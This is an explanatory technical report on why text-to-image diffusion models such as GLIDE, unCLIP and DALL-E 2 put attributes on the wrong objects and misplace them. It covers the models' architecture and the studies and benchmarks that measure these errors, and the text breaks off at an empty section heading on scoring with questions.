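# Why text-to-image diffusion models attach attributes to the wrong objects and misplace objects relative to one another

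## What parts does a text-to-image diffusion model have, and what can go wrong with a described scene?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes that noise in many small steps, guided by the prompt. Given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", the model may draw both cubes well but put the wrong one on top, or colour both red. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) used this prompt in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* to test two OpenAI models, GLIDE and unCLIP, and found that unCLIP had more trouble with it.

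The picture must meet three requirements to match the prompt. It must contain two cubes, one must be red and the other blue, and the red cube must be above the blue one. Giving each object the colour, shape, size or material that the prompt assigns to it is called attribute binding. The position of one object relative to another is called a spatial relation.

Four errors can follow. In an omission, an object from the prompt is missing, so the picture shows only one cube. In an attribute swap, the two objects exchange attributes. In attribute leakage, an attribute meant for one object also appears on another, so both cubes come out red or the blue one has a red face. In a relation reversal, both objects appear, but their arrangement is the opposite of the one described.

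When both objects are cubes, swapping their colors and reversing their positions give the same picture, a blue cube on a red one, so you can't tell from the image which error occurred. You can tell if the objects have different shapes. If the prompt is "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", a color swap gives a blue cube on a red sphere, while a position reversal gives a blue sphere on a red cube. Later work often uses prompts of this kind, such as "red cube to the left of a blue sphere" in *CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026).

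Papers use different names for these errors. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, use the terms "interchanged attributes" and "missing objects", and count leakage even when the wrong colour covers only part of the second object. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, call omission "catastrophic neglect". Some pictures fit none of the four types. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) gives the example of a triangular clock where the prompt asked for an oval one, and no other object in the prompt was the source of the wrong shape. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) adds the hybrid, in which two objects fuse into one.

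These errors are separate from how well a picture is drawn. *Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026), which classifies defects in generated images, counts green eyes as a misalignment if the prompt specified blue ones, but distorted eyes as an artifact regardless of the prompt. A picture can therefore have no artifacts and still not match the prompt at all. As Chen and colleagues point out, it can also contain every concept in the prompt and still be wrong. If a red cube and a blue sphere swap colours, "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" are all still present.

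A scene is also right only if every part of it is right. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) assumes as its baseline that a model meets each kind of requirement independently, so the chance of meeting them all is the product of the separate chances. On that assumption, a model that met each of three requirements 80% of the time would get the whole scene right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

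### From the prompt to the picture

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many image generators reuse the text-processing half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares images with captions. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 entries, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

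The tokens then go to the text encoder, a network that turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors depend on context. The word "cube" occurs twice in the example prompt as the same token, so its two vectors can differ only because of its position and the words around it. Chefer and colleagues describe the same process for "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", where the vector for "cat" takes in information from "blue". In CLIP's text encoder, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for the first "cube" can reflect "red" but not "blue", while the vector for the second can reflect both.

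The next part is the denoiser, the network that makes the picture. At each step it receives the current noisy image, the step number and the token vectors. In many systems it works at a small size, called the base resolution, because denoising large images takes a lot of computation. The base resolution is 64×64 pixels in GLIDE and unCLIP.

The upsampler, a second diffusion model, then enlarges this image and adds detail. It also starts from noise, and it receives the small image as input at every step. GLIDE's upsampler receives the caption as well. unCLIP uses two upsamplers in succession, one from 64 to 256 pixels a side and the other from 256 to 1,024, and neither receives the caption.

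### Denoising

Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2024) explain in *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* that diffusion models consist of two processes. The forward process, which involves no learning, adds noise to a real image until only noise is left. The backward process removes noise, and a network has to learn how to do this.

The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. One round of training goes as follows:

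1. Take an image $x_0$ from the training data.
2. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (Ho and his co-authors set $T$ to 1,000).
3. Draw random noise $\epsilon$, one number for every value in the image.
4. Mix the two: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at the first step, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last.
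5. Give the network the mixture, let it predict the noise, and adjust its parameters to reduce the squared error.

The original recipe used no captions. A text-to-image model adds the text vectors $c$ as an input, and the loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images, captions, steps and noise. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image. The mixture is known, so an estimate of the noise gives an estimate of what lies beneath it, and *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) rewrites the loss in just this way. The formula has no separate term for objects, colours or positions. A caption affects the loss only in so far as it makes the noise easier to predict.

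To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works back to $x_0$. Each step computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains after a single noising step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these values up to step $t$. At each step, the sampler predicts the noise, subtracts a small part of it, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$ (none at the last step). Later samplers need far fewer than 1,000 steps. Chefer and colleagues used 50 with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, and observed that the final steps no longer move objects.

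### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser trained in this way often follows its prompt only loosely. The common remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the caption is sometimes replaced with an empty one, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

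$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty caption and $s$ is the guidance scale, following the notation in *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). Ho and Salimans instead use a weight $w$, with $s = 1 + w$.

For the red value of one pixel in the upper half of the cube picture, the model might predict noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.1 with it. The prompt lowers the prediction, so the step subtracts less and leaves the pixel redder. At $s = 1$ the sampler uses 0.1, the prediction with the prompt. At $s = 3$ it uses 0.2 + 3 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.1, which makes the pixel redder still.

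Nichol and colleagues asked people which of two images better matched a caption and converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Images made with classifier-free guidance at scale 3 scored 110.9 and unguided ones scored −106.2, a gap that corresponds to winning about 78% of direct comparisons. Raising the scale also makes images for the same prompt more alike. Guidance doesn't check whether the scene is correct, and it enlarges whatever difference the prompt makes to the prediction. If the prompt pushes the lower cube towards red as well, a higher scale pushes it further towards red.

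### Cross-attention

The token vectors reach the image through cross-attention, a mechanism by which each region of the image draws information from the words. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, write it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

Each image region has a query (a row of $Q$), and each token has a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each, scores how well the region and token match. The softmax function turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the region receives the weighted average of the tokens' values.

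Consider an image with only two regions, top and bottom, and a prompt with only two words, "red" and "blue". Let the value of "red" be (1, 0) and that of "blue" be (0, 1), so that what a region receives is simply its pair of weights. If the top region has a score of 2 for "red" and 0 for "blue", its weights are $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12. Equal scores give 0.5 and 0.5. Different scores then lead to different pictures:

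| Top region (red, blue) | Bottom region (red, blue) | Colours the regions receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.88 | red above blue, as the prompt asks |
| 0.12, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.12 | blue above red |
| 0.88, 0.12 | 0.50, 0.50 | red above a mixture of both |
| 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 | mostly red in both places |

Chefer and colleagues stress that a word can go almost unused across the whole image, as the last row illustrates. The weights of each region must add up to 1, but no region has to give much weight to any particular word.

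A real denoiser is much more complicated than this. It has many cross-attention layers, which in Stable Diffusion work on grids from 64×64 regions down to 8×8, and each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel. The values have hundreds of components and carry much more than a colour. Between these layers are self-attention layers, in which image regions draw information from one another instead of from the text, so colour information that reaches one region can spread to others. GLIDE merges the two kinds of layer, so each region can draw on words and other regions at once. The words "on top of" enter the network in the same way as "red", as a few more token vectors. The toy case shows what the formula permits, but experiments are needed to find out how real networks produce their errors.

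### CLIP

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns a whole image or a whole caption into a single vector, called the CLIP embedding. Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar vectors.

CLIP measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. CLIP first scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes. If an image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a caption with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6, so CLIP ranks the first caption as the better match. Real embeddings have many more numbers; the image embeddings in unCLIP have 1,024.

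Image generators use CLIP in several ways. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, which gives the denoiser a vector for each token in the prompt. unCLIP predicts a CLIP embedding of the whole image from the caption and uses it to guide the denoiser, so much of the prompt's content has to fit into that one vector. CLIP can also be used to score how well a finished image matches its prompt, by taking the dot product of their embeddings.

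### Pixels and latents

GLIDE and unCLIP denoise pixels. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a type that Rombach and colleagues developed because training the strongest pixel models often took hundreds of GPU days, and much of that time went to modeling detail that no viewer would notice. They first train an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and whose second half reconstructs the image from it. They then train the diffusion model to denoise latents, using the loss given above with the latent $z$ in place of the image $x$.

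The width and height of the image shrink by a factor $f$. Rombach and his co-authors tested values from 1 (plain pixels) to 32. With $f = 8$, a 512×512-pixel picture becomes a 64×64 grid. GLIDE's base image is also 64×64 pixels, but each pixel holds only one colour, while a cell of the latent holds several numbers that encode the detail of an 8×8 block. After denoising, the second half of the autoencoder converts the latent into the full picture in a single pass, without access to the prompt.

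## How do GLIDE and unCLIP differ, and which scenes did they get wrong?

OpenAI published GLIDE in December 2021 and unCLIP in April 2022, and four researchers worked on both. The two denoisers have the same architecture, but GLIDE's receives only the caption, while unCLIP's also receives a CLIP image embedding predicted from the caption.

### GLIDE: the caption goes straight to the denoiser

GLIDE's text encoder is a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has 24 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nichol and colleagues trained it specifically for GLIDE, together with the image part of the model, which has another 2.3 billion parameters.

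GLIDE feeds the text encoder's output into the denoiser in two places. OpenAI had adapted the denoiser from a model that generated images of a given class, such as a breed of dog, and took one vector representing that class as input. GLIDE replaces the class vector with the vector of the caption's last token, which serves as a rough summary of the caption. It also sends the vectors of all the caption's tokens to every attention layer. Each layer converts them to its own vector size and adds them to the vectors that image regions can attend to.

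This list grows with the caption, so a prompt with four objects usually yields more vectors than a prompt with one. GLIDE passes these vectors to its attention layers without first compressing them into a single vector. unCLIP has a stage that does something close to that compression.

### unCLIP: first an embedding, then a picture

unCLIP splits the task in two. If $y$ is the caption, $x$ the image and $z$ the CLIP embedding of that image, then

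$$P(x\mid y) = P(x, z\mid y) = P(x\mid z, y)\,P(z\mid y).$$

The first equality holds because CLIP always gives the same image the same embedding, so adding $z$ to $x$ adds no information. The second is the chain rule of probability. The prior models $P(z\mid y)$, the distribution of image embeddings given a caption, and the decoder models $P(x\mid z,y)$, the distribution of images given an embedding and a caption. In principle this split loses nothing, because even if $z$ did not encode which cube is red, a perfect decoder could still get that from $y$.

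NYU's *Text to Image models*, a lecture that includes Aditya Ramesh's own slides on the system, breaks generation into three steps:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. The prior draws an image embedding $z$, given the caption and the text embedding.
3. The decoder draws a 64×64 image, given the caption and $z$.

The upsamplers then enlarge the result.

CLIP's training makes matching text and image embeddings similar, but unCLIP still uses a prior to turn one into the other because one caption fits many images. "A red cube on top of a blue cube" leaves the background, lighting and camera angle open, and an image embedding can record these details where a text embedding can't. Ramesh and colleagues tested the effect of removing the prior using FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones (lower is better). A small but complete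 unCLIP scored 7.99, and a small decoder trained on text embeddings scored 9.16. Feeding text embeddings to the unCLIP decoder in place of image embeddings gave 16.55. When people compared the complete system with the decoder trained on text embeddings, the complete system won 57.0% of the time on photorealism and 53.1% on caption match, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the prior improved caption match only slightly, if at all.

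The better of their two priors is itself a diffusion model, but it denoises a vector of 1,024 numbers instead of a picture. It is a Transformer, and its input is a sequence made up of the encoded caption, the CLIP text embedding, the step number and the noisy image embedding. From these it predicts the clean embedding directly, with the loss

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert f_\theta(z^{(t)}, t, y) - z\rVert^2\,\right],$$

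where $z^{(t)}$ is the embedding after $t$ steps of noise and $f_\theta$ is the prior. At generation time the system draws two candidates and keeps the one with the larger dot product with the text embedding. This can only weed out errors that CLIP's own matching score detects.

The other prior is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the embedding piece by piece. Ramesh and colleagues first compressed the embedding's 1,024 numbers to 319, with almost no loss, and ordered them by how much they vary across images. Pictures decoded from only the first few numbers kept the types of object in the scene, but the objects' shapes and exact form appeared only with more numbers.

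The decoder adds a projection of the embedding $z$ to the vector that encodes the step number. It also projects $z$ into four extra tokens and appends them to the text encoder's output, so that image regions can attend to them as they do to words.

The decoder also kept GLIDE's text pathway. Ramesh and colleagues hoped the denoiser would use it to learn things that CLIP fails to capture, such as "variable binding", but they found that it "offers little help in this regard". They give no figures for this.

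One possible reason, which Ramesh and colleagues did not test, is how they trained the decoder. They removed the caption from half of the training examples and $z$ from a tenth, so the decoder had to work from the caption alone only about 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1). In most other cases it had $z$, the CLIP embedding of the image it was learning to reproduce, which usually contains far more information about that image than a caption does. The decoder may therefore have learned to rely on $z$ and make little use of the caption. When they gave the trained decoder only a caption, the samples were clearly worse than with a CLIP embedding.

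CLIP stayed fixed while the prior and decoder trained, so if the decoder put a colour on the wrong object, the resulting loss could change the decoder but not the embedding.

### The red and blue cubes

Ramesh and colleagues show one panel of samples from each model for the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and report that unCLIP performs worse than GLIDE. They do not say how many images were correct for either model.

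A few samples can't establish how often a model succeeds. If a model gets the scene right half the time, its measured success rate in a grid of 16 images, a size both papers use elsewhere, could easily fall anywhere between 25% and 75%. Success on one prompt also doesn't show whether the model would succeed with other colours, shapes or arrangements.

The choice of prompt may also have favoured GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues had already used the same prompt for one of the hand-picked pictures at the start of their paper, so OpenAI knew that GLIDE could get it right at least some of the time. Ramesh and colleagues treat the errors as binding failures, but with two cubes, some could equally be relation reversals.

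Besides the embedding, the models probably differed in how long they were trained. Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE's base model for 2.5 million iterations, while unCLIP's decoder was trained for 800,000 at the same batch size. Unless OpenAI trained a new GLIDE for the comparison, GLIDE's denoiser had processed about three times as many training examples as unCLIP's decoder.

Outside researchers can't easily settle the matter by generating more samples, because OpenAI released only a small version of GLIDE, trained on filtered data, and didn't release any code or models for unCLIP. In *un2CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had to use Stable unCLIP, an open implementation built on Stable Diffusion.

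### Reconstructing existing images

A different test in the unCLIP paper gives better evidence of where the errors come from. It starts from an image instead of a caption. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into an embedding, and the decoder generates a new image from that embedding. Li and colleagues use the same procedure to find which features the encoder leaves out.

Ramesh and colleagues show reconstructions of three images that they describe as difficult binding problems. For two of the images, the reconstructions mix up the colours of two objects. For the third, the decoder does not reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes.

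This test doesn't use the prior, so the prior can't have caused these errors. Either the image encoder did not record which colour belonged to which object, or the decoder did not use that information. The prior could still add errors when unCLIP generates an image from a caption.

The reconstruction also depends on the starting noise. Ramesh and colleagues describe how to run the decoder backwards to find the noise that produces a given image. With both that noise and the embedding, the decoder reproduces the image accurately, because the noise contains the information the embedding lacks. The mixed-up reconstructions therefore presumably started from fresh noise, with only the embedding to supply information about the original.

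Another experiment in the same paper weakens the case for blaming the embedding alone. Given a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" over it, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to the label "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet from the embedding of this picture, the decoder usually drew apples and never iPods. An embedding can therefore hold information that doesn't show up when CLIP matches images with labels.

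The same may be true of binding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that simple classifiers could recover each object's colour from CLIP image embeddings of computer-generated scenes with 96% accuracy, so the decoder may well cause the binding errors.

### What human raters preferred

Ramesh and colleagues also ran a larger comparison between unCLIP and GLIDE. For photorealism and caption match, raters chose between two images. For diversity, they chose between two grids of 16 images for the same caption. In every case they could also answer "Not sure". The results, with 95% confidence intervals, show how often unCLIP won:

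| unCLIP's prior | Photorealism | Caption match | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 47.1% ± 3.1 | 41.1% ± 3.0 | 62.6% ± 3.0 |
| Diffusion | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 45.3% ± 3.0 | 70.5% ± 2.8 |

unCLIP with the diffusion prior was about equal to GLIDE on photorealism, since the confidence interval includes 50%. GLIDE matched captions somewhat better, and unCLIP produced much more varied images. The choice of prior changed unCLIP's caption-match score by about four points, though the confidence intervals for the two priors overlap.

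The caption-match result is weak evidence that unCLIP is worse at binding. The comparison followed the GLIDE paper's protocol, which used captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Typical examples are "a green train is coming down the tracks" and "a small kitchen with a low ceiling". Few captions like these require a model to keep two colours on two similar objects, so a model could bind attributes badly and lose little in this test.

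The gap also depends on the sampling settings, which Ramesh and colleagues had chosen for all the models to maximise an automated estimate of photorealism. When they lowered GLIDE's guidance scale to 2.0, GLIDE came very close to unCLIP on photorealism and caption match, but its images were still less varied.

### Why a fixed embedding keeps images varied

unCLIP's advantage in diversity comes from the order in which it makes its choices. As Nichol and colleagues explain, the formula for classifier-free guidance comes from an implicit classifier,

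$$p(c\mid x) \propto \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)},$$

where $c$ is whatever the denoiser receives as a condition. Guidance favours images that are much more likely with the condition than without it. In GLIDE the condition is the caption, and the images that score best on this ratio tend to resemble one another. Ramesh and colleagues show this with the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table." As they raised GLIDE's guidance scale, the camera angle, colours and sizes in its pictures converged.

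In unCLIP, the prior draws $z$ before the decoder starts, and $z$ determines much of the image's content. Ramesh and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and raised only the decoder's guidance scale. Lighting and shadows became more realistic, but the content stayed the same, so the pictures remained as varied as before. They left the prior unguided when comparing the models' aesthetic quality because guiding it made the results worse.

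The same design may also preserve a binding error, although this is an inference from how the system works that Ramesh and colleagues did not test. If the prior draws an embedding that corresponds to a blue cube on a red one, a higher guidance scale favours images that fit this embedding and so makes the wrong arrangement more likely. If the embedding does not specify which cube is which colour, both arrangements fit it equally well and guidance towards $z$ favours neither. Only the caption could correct the error at this stage, through the text pathway that had turned out to help little.

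One could test whether the error comes from the embedding or the decoder by generating many images from each of several embeddings for the same prompt. If it comes from the embedding, some embeddings should produce the wrong arrangement almost every time and others almost never. If the decoder introduces it separately in each image, every embedding should produce the wrong arrangement at a similar rate.

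### Where GLIDE failed

GLIDE also made errors, although its design includes no CLIP embedding. Nichol and colleagues list four prompts that it failed to follow: an eight-legged cat, a bicycle that runs on tracks, a mouse that hunts a lion, and a car with triangular wheels. They call these "highly unusual objects or scenarios" and do not propose a cause. All four prompts contradict what most pictures of these things look like. The car prompt gives a part an unusual shape, and the mouse prompt reverses the animals' usual roles. None of the four is quite like the cube prompt, where the model must match two colours to two objects.

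GLIDE could also have difficulty with complex prompts, which is partly why Nichol and colleagues added an editing mode. They first generated an empty scene from the prompt "a cozy living room", then marked one area after another and asked for a painting on the wall, a coffee table and a vase of flowers. This produces a complex scene, but the person marking the areas decides where everything goes, so the model has much less to infer from the text.

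Model size also mattered. Nichol and colleagues trained two GLIDE models with 300 million parameters, one on the same data as the full 3.5-billion-parameter model and the other on a smaller, filtered dataset. They compared single, unselected samples for four prompts and observed that the smaller models "often fail at binding attributes to objects", as with "a corgi wearing a red bowtie and purple party hat". The smaller models were also worse at composing scenes such as the red and blue cubes.

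Four prompts are few, but the result matters for the CLIP explanation because the small models failed at binding even though they had no CLIP image embedding that could lose it. We can't tell from this which part of the network was too small. The full model's text encoder alone has 1.2 billion parameters, so a model with 300 million in total must have a much smaller text encoder as well as a smaller denoiser.

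A human evaluation of the small and large models, both trained on the full dataset, gives a rough idea of how much size contributed to caption match in general. These are the Elo ratings:

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | −136.4 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | −27.1 | 140.5 |

With guidance, the large model rated about 70 points above the small one, which corresponds to winning 60% of direct comparisons. Guidance made a larger difference, adding 207 points for the small model and 168 for the large one. The ratings do not separate binding errors from other mismatches.

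### The causes that OpenAI's researchers proposed

Ramesh and colleagues put forward separate explanations for three weaknesses of unCLIP:

| Weakness | Proposed cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes on the wrong objects | The CLIP embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects" | None |
| Garbled writing, as on a sign that should read "deep learning" | The embedding may not record spelling precisely, and splitting words into tokens makes this worse | None |
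| Poor detail in complex scenes | The decoder produces a 64×64 image, which the upsamplers then enlarge | A higher base resolution, at a higher computing cost |

The unCLIP paper presents all three explanations as hypotheses. Its evidence for the binding hypothesis is the cube samples and the three reconstructions. For the resolution hypothesis, its evidence is how little fine detail appears in samples of a dog in a field by a lake and of Times Square.

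Ramesh and colleagues blamed the small base image only for missing detail, not for the binding errors. It also can't explain why unCLIP did worse than GLIDE on the cubes, because GLIDE's base image is the same size. They did not discuss whether a small base image contributes to errors that both models make.

The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that an embedding could contain the pairing of colours and objects in a form the decoder had not learned to use. The remedy would then be a better decoder rather than a better embedding. The unCLIP paper also doesn't explain placement errors such as a reversed "on top of". The closest it comes is the reconstruction with the wrong relative sizes.

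### Branwen's case against unCLIP

In a 2022 essay, *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that unCLIP caused DALL-E 2's trouble with complex scenes and that known techniques would fix it. He was disagreeing with some observers who took the trouble as a sign that image generators lacked something fundamental.

He observed that DALL-E 2 usually drew the individual objects well but arranged them wrongly, and concluded that the denoiser and upsamplers were working properly from bad instructions: "CLIP gave GLIDE the wrong blueprint and that is irreversible". He cited GLIDE's better rendering of cubes as evidence, but noted that OpenAI had published no extensive or quantitative comparison.

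Branwen gave two reasons why CLIP would produce such a blueprint. An embedding has a fixed size, so it must eventually leave things out as a scene gains more objects and details. CLIP is also trained to distinguish matching captions from non-matching ones, which seldom requires it to learn how objects are arranged. To learn to tell a red box on a blue box from a blue box on a red one, it would need many pairs of images with the same objects in different arrangements, and captions that state the difference, but such pairs are rare. This second reason applies directly to the cubes, while the first has less force there because two objects and two colours should fit in a vector of 1,024 numbers.

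He also blamed CLIP's text encoder, which has only about 60 million parameters in the base version of CLIP, and recommended replacing it with a large language model. This part of his argument fits unCLIP less well, because OpenAI used a larger CLIP and both the prior and the decoder also process the caption directly through much larger text encoders of their own.

As a short-term fix, Branwen suggested that OpenAI let users generate complex scenes directly with GLIDE, or start a picture in GLIDE and finish it in DALL-E 2. He later added notes on how his forecasts had turned out. In 2026 he wrote that the severe problems with writing inside images were "now largely forgotten", but the notes do not cover complex scenes.

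Branwen was right that the cube samples gave no reason to blame diffusion models as a whole, since GLIDE is also a diffusion model. But unCLIP's design can't be the only cause of binding errors, because the small GLIDE models made them too. Feng et al. and Chefer et al. soon documented such errors in Stable Diffusion, which has no prior and gives its denoiser a vector for each word.

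## How are binding and placement errors measured, and how often do models make them?

OpenAI's papers on GLIDE and unCLIP showed binding errors but did not count the errors. Researchers outside the company began counting them in 2022, after OpenAI released DALL-E 2, its product based on unCLIP. They could only prompt the model and judge its pictures.

### Relations in DALL-E 2

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested 15 relations that research on perception, language and child development treats as basic. Eight were physical: in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over and tied to. The other seven required an agent: pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping and hindering. For each relation, they drew five random pairs from a list of six objects, such as a box and a teacup, and six agents, such as a child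 and an iguana. This gave 75 prompts, such as "a teacup under a cylinder". The prompts named no colours or materials, so attribute binding did not affect the results.

DALL-E 2 produced 18 images for each prompt, for a total of 1,350. Each of 169 raters saw the images for ten prompts and selected the ones that matched. On average, they accepted 22.2% of the images (95% confidence interval 18.3% to 26.6%). The rate was 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations involving an agent. Conwell and Ullman suggest that relations involving an agent scored higher partly because raters could interpret those images more generously. For example, an image of one robot touching another could pass for "a robot helping a robot".

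"Touching" had the highest acceptance rate of any relation, 42%, but the rate varied widely between prompts. Raters accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 also drew "a spoon in a cup" easily but not "a cup on a spoon". Conwell and Ullman conclude that the model succeeded mainly where its training images showed the arrangement.

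Raters judged only whether a picture matched its prompt, so the rejected pictures include ones with a missing object or with two objects fused into one. The 22% therefore doesn't measure how often models reverse a relation. Two animals may also be harder to draw together than a child and a bowl, whatever the relation between them.

Later models did much better on this kind of prompt. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) compared DALL-E 3, released in 2023, with the original DALL-E 2 results. DALL-E 3 scored higher on every relation. For "on", "near" and "in", average agreement that the picture matched the prompt was above 80%, compared with below 40% for DALL-E 2.

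### One word for two objects

Given the prompt "a fish and a gold ingot", DALL-E 2 drew a gold ingot and a golden fish. Rassin and colleagues (2022) studied such errors, which this report calls attribute leakage, in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*. To check whether the model would draw golden fish anyway, they also tried "a fish and an ingot", and no golden fish appeared. They generated 12 images for each prompt in six such pairs. The attribute appeared on the wrong object in 97.2% of images when the prompt contained the attribute word, and in 15.2% when it did not.

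In a prompt that mentions a fish and a gold ingot, "gold" describes only the ingot, but DALL-E 2 applied it to the fish as well. This error was likely because the prompt did not specify the fish's colour and gold is a plausible colour for a fish. More specific wording usually prevented such mix-ups. For example, "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" often produced both the animal and a baseball bat, but "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

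Nouns could also leak into other objects. "A zebra and a street" gave streets with striped crossings, while "a zebra and a gravel street" did not. Over ten pairs of this kind, the leakage rate was 92.5% for the first type of prompt and 6.6% for the second. In one case, the leaking word was not in the prompt. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" describes a crane without naming it, and DALL-E 2 drew both the bird and the machine.

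Rassin and colleagues take the crane as a sign that the model first turns words into concepts and then draws the concepts. That would fit unCLIP's two stages, the prior and the decoder. But they tested only the finished product and leave open whether the fault lies in the text encoding, the image generation or both.

The researchers chose prompts to provoke leakage, so their percentages don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The percentages also don't apply to the red and blue cubes, where each object has its own colour. Stable Diffusion seemed to leak less often in their preliminary trials, which they attributed to its ignoring the prompt more often. An attribute can leak from one object to another only if the model draws both, so a model that is better at drawing both can show more leakage.

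### Scoring with an object detector

Human raters are too slow and expensive for comparing dozens of models. CLIP's similarity score for an image and its prompt can be computed automatically, but it is a single number that does not show which part of the prompt the model got wrong. It also matched the judgments of Conwell and Ullman's raters only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.39 across their prompts.

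Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, split the judgment into small checks that existing vision software can carry out. Take the prompt "a photo of a red apple to the left of a blue bowl". GenEval tests colour and position in separate prompts, but the steps are the same:

1. An object detector looks for an apple and a bowl, and returns a box and an outline for each. If it can't find one of them, the image fails, and GenEval records an omission.
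2. A script compares the centres of the boxes. Suppose the apple's centre is 120 pixels from the left edge and the bowl's is 360. The apple is then 240 pixels further left, and the image passes. The gap must exceed a minimum that depends on the size of the boxes, so two objects that largely overlap count as neither left nor right of each other. If the centres were the other way round, the image would have a relation reversal.
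3. The script crops the image to the apple, paints everything around it grey, and has CLIP compare the result with captions such as "a photo of a red apple" and "a photo of a blue apple", one for each of 11 colours. It then does the same for the bowl. The best matches should be red and blue. A blue apple and a red bowl would be an attribute swap, and red for both would be leakage.

An image scores 1 if it passes every check that applies to its prompt and 0 otherwise.

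The grey paint in the third step helps CLIP agree much more closely with human annotators. Ghosh and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.01 when CLIP judged the two colours from the whole image and 0.49 with cropping and masking, compared with 0.65 between human annotators. GenEval therefore has to show CLIP one object at a time to check binding.

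Across all categories, GenEval agreed with annotators on 83% of images, while annotators agreed with one another on 88%. A CLIP similarity score agreed with annotators on 80% when Ghosh and colleagues tuned its pass threshold separately for each category. GenEval's mistakes typically involved overlapping objects of the same type, drawings (its detector was trained on photographs), and objects with holes (the background showing through interferes with the colour check).

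The benchmark has 553 prompts, with four images per prompt, in six categories: single objects, two objects, counting, the colour of one object, position, and the colours of two objects. The last category, often called colour attribution, tests attribute binding only for colour, not for shape, size or material. The objects come from a list of 80, including toothbrushes and giraffes. The position prompts use only "above", "below", "to the left of" and "to the right of".

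### Scoring with questions

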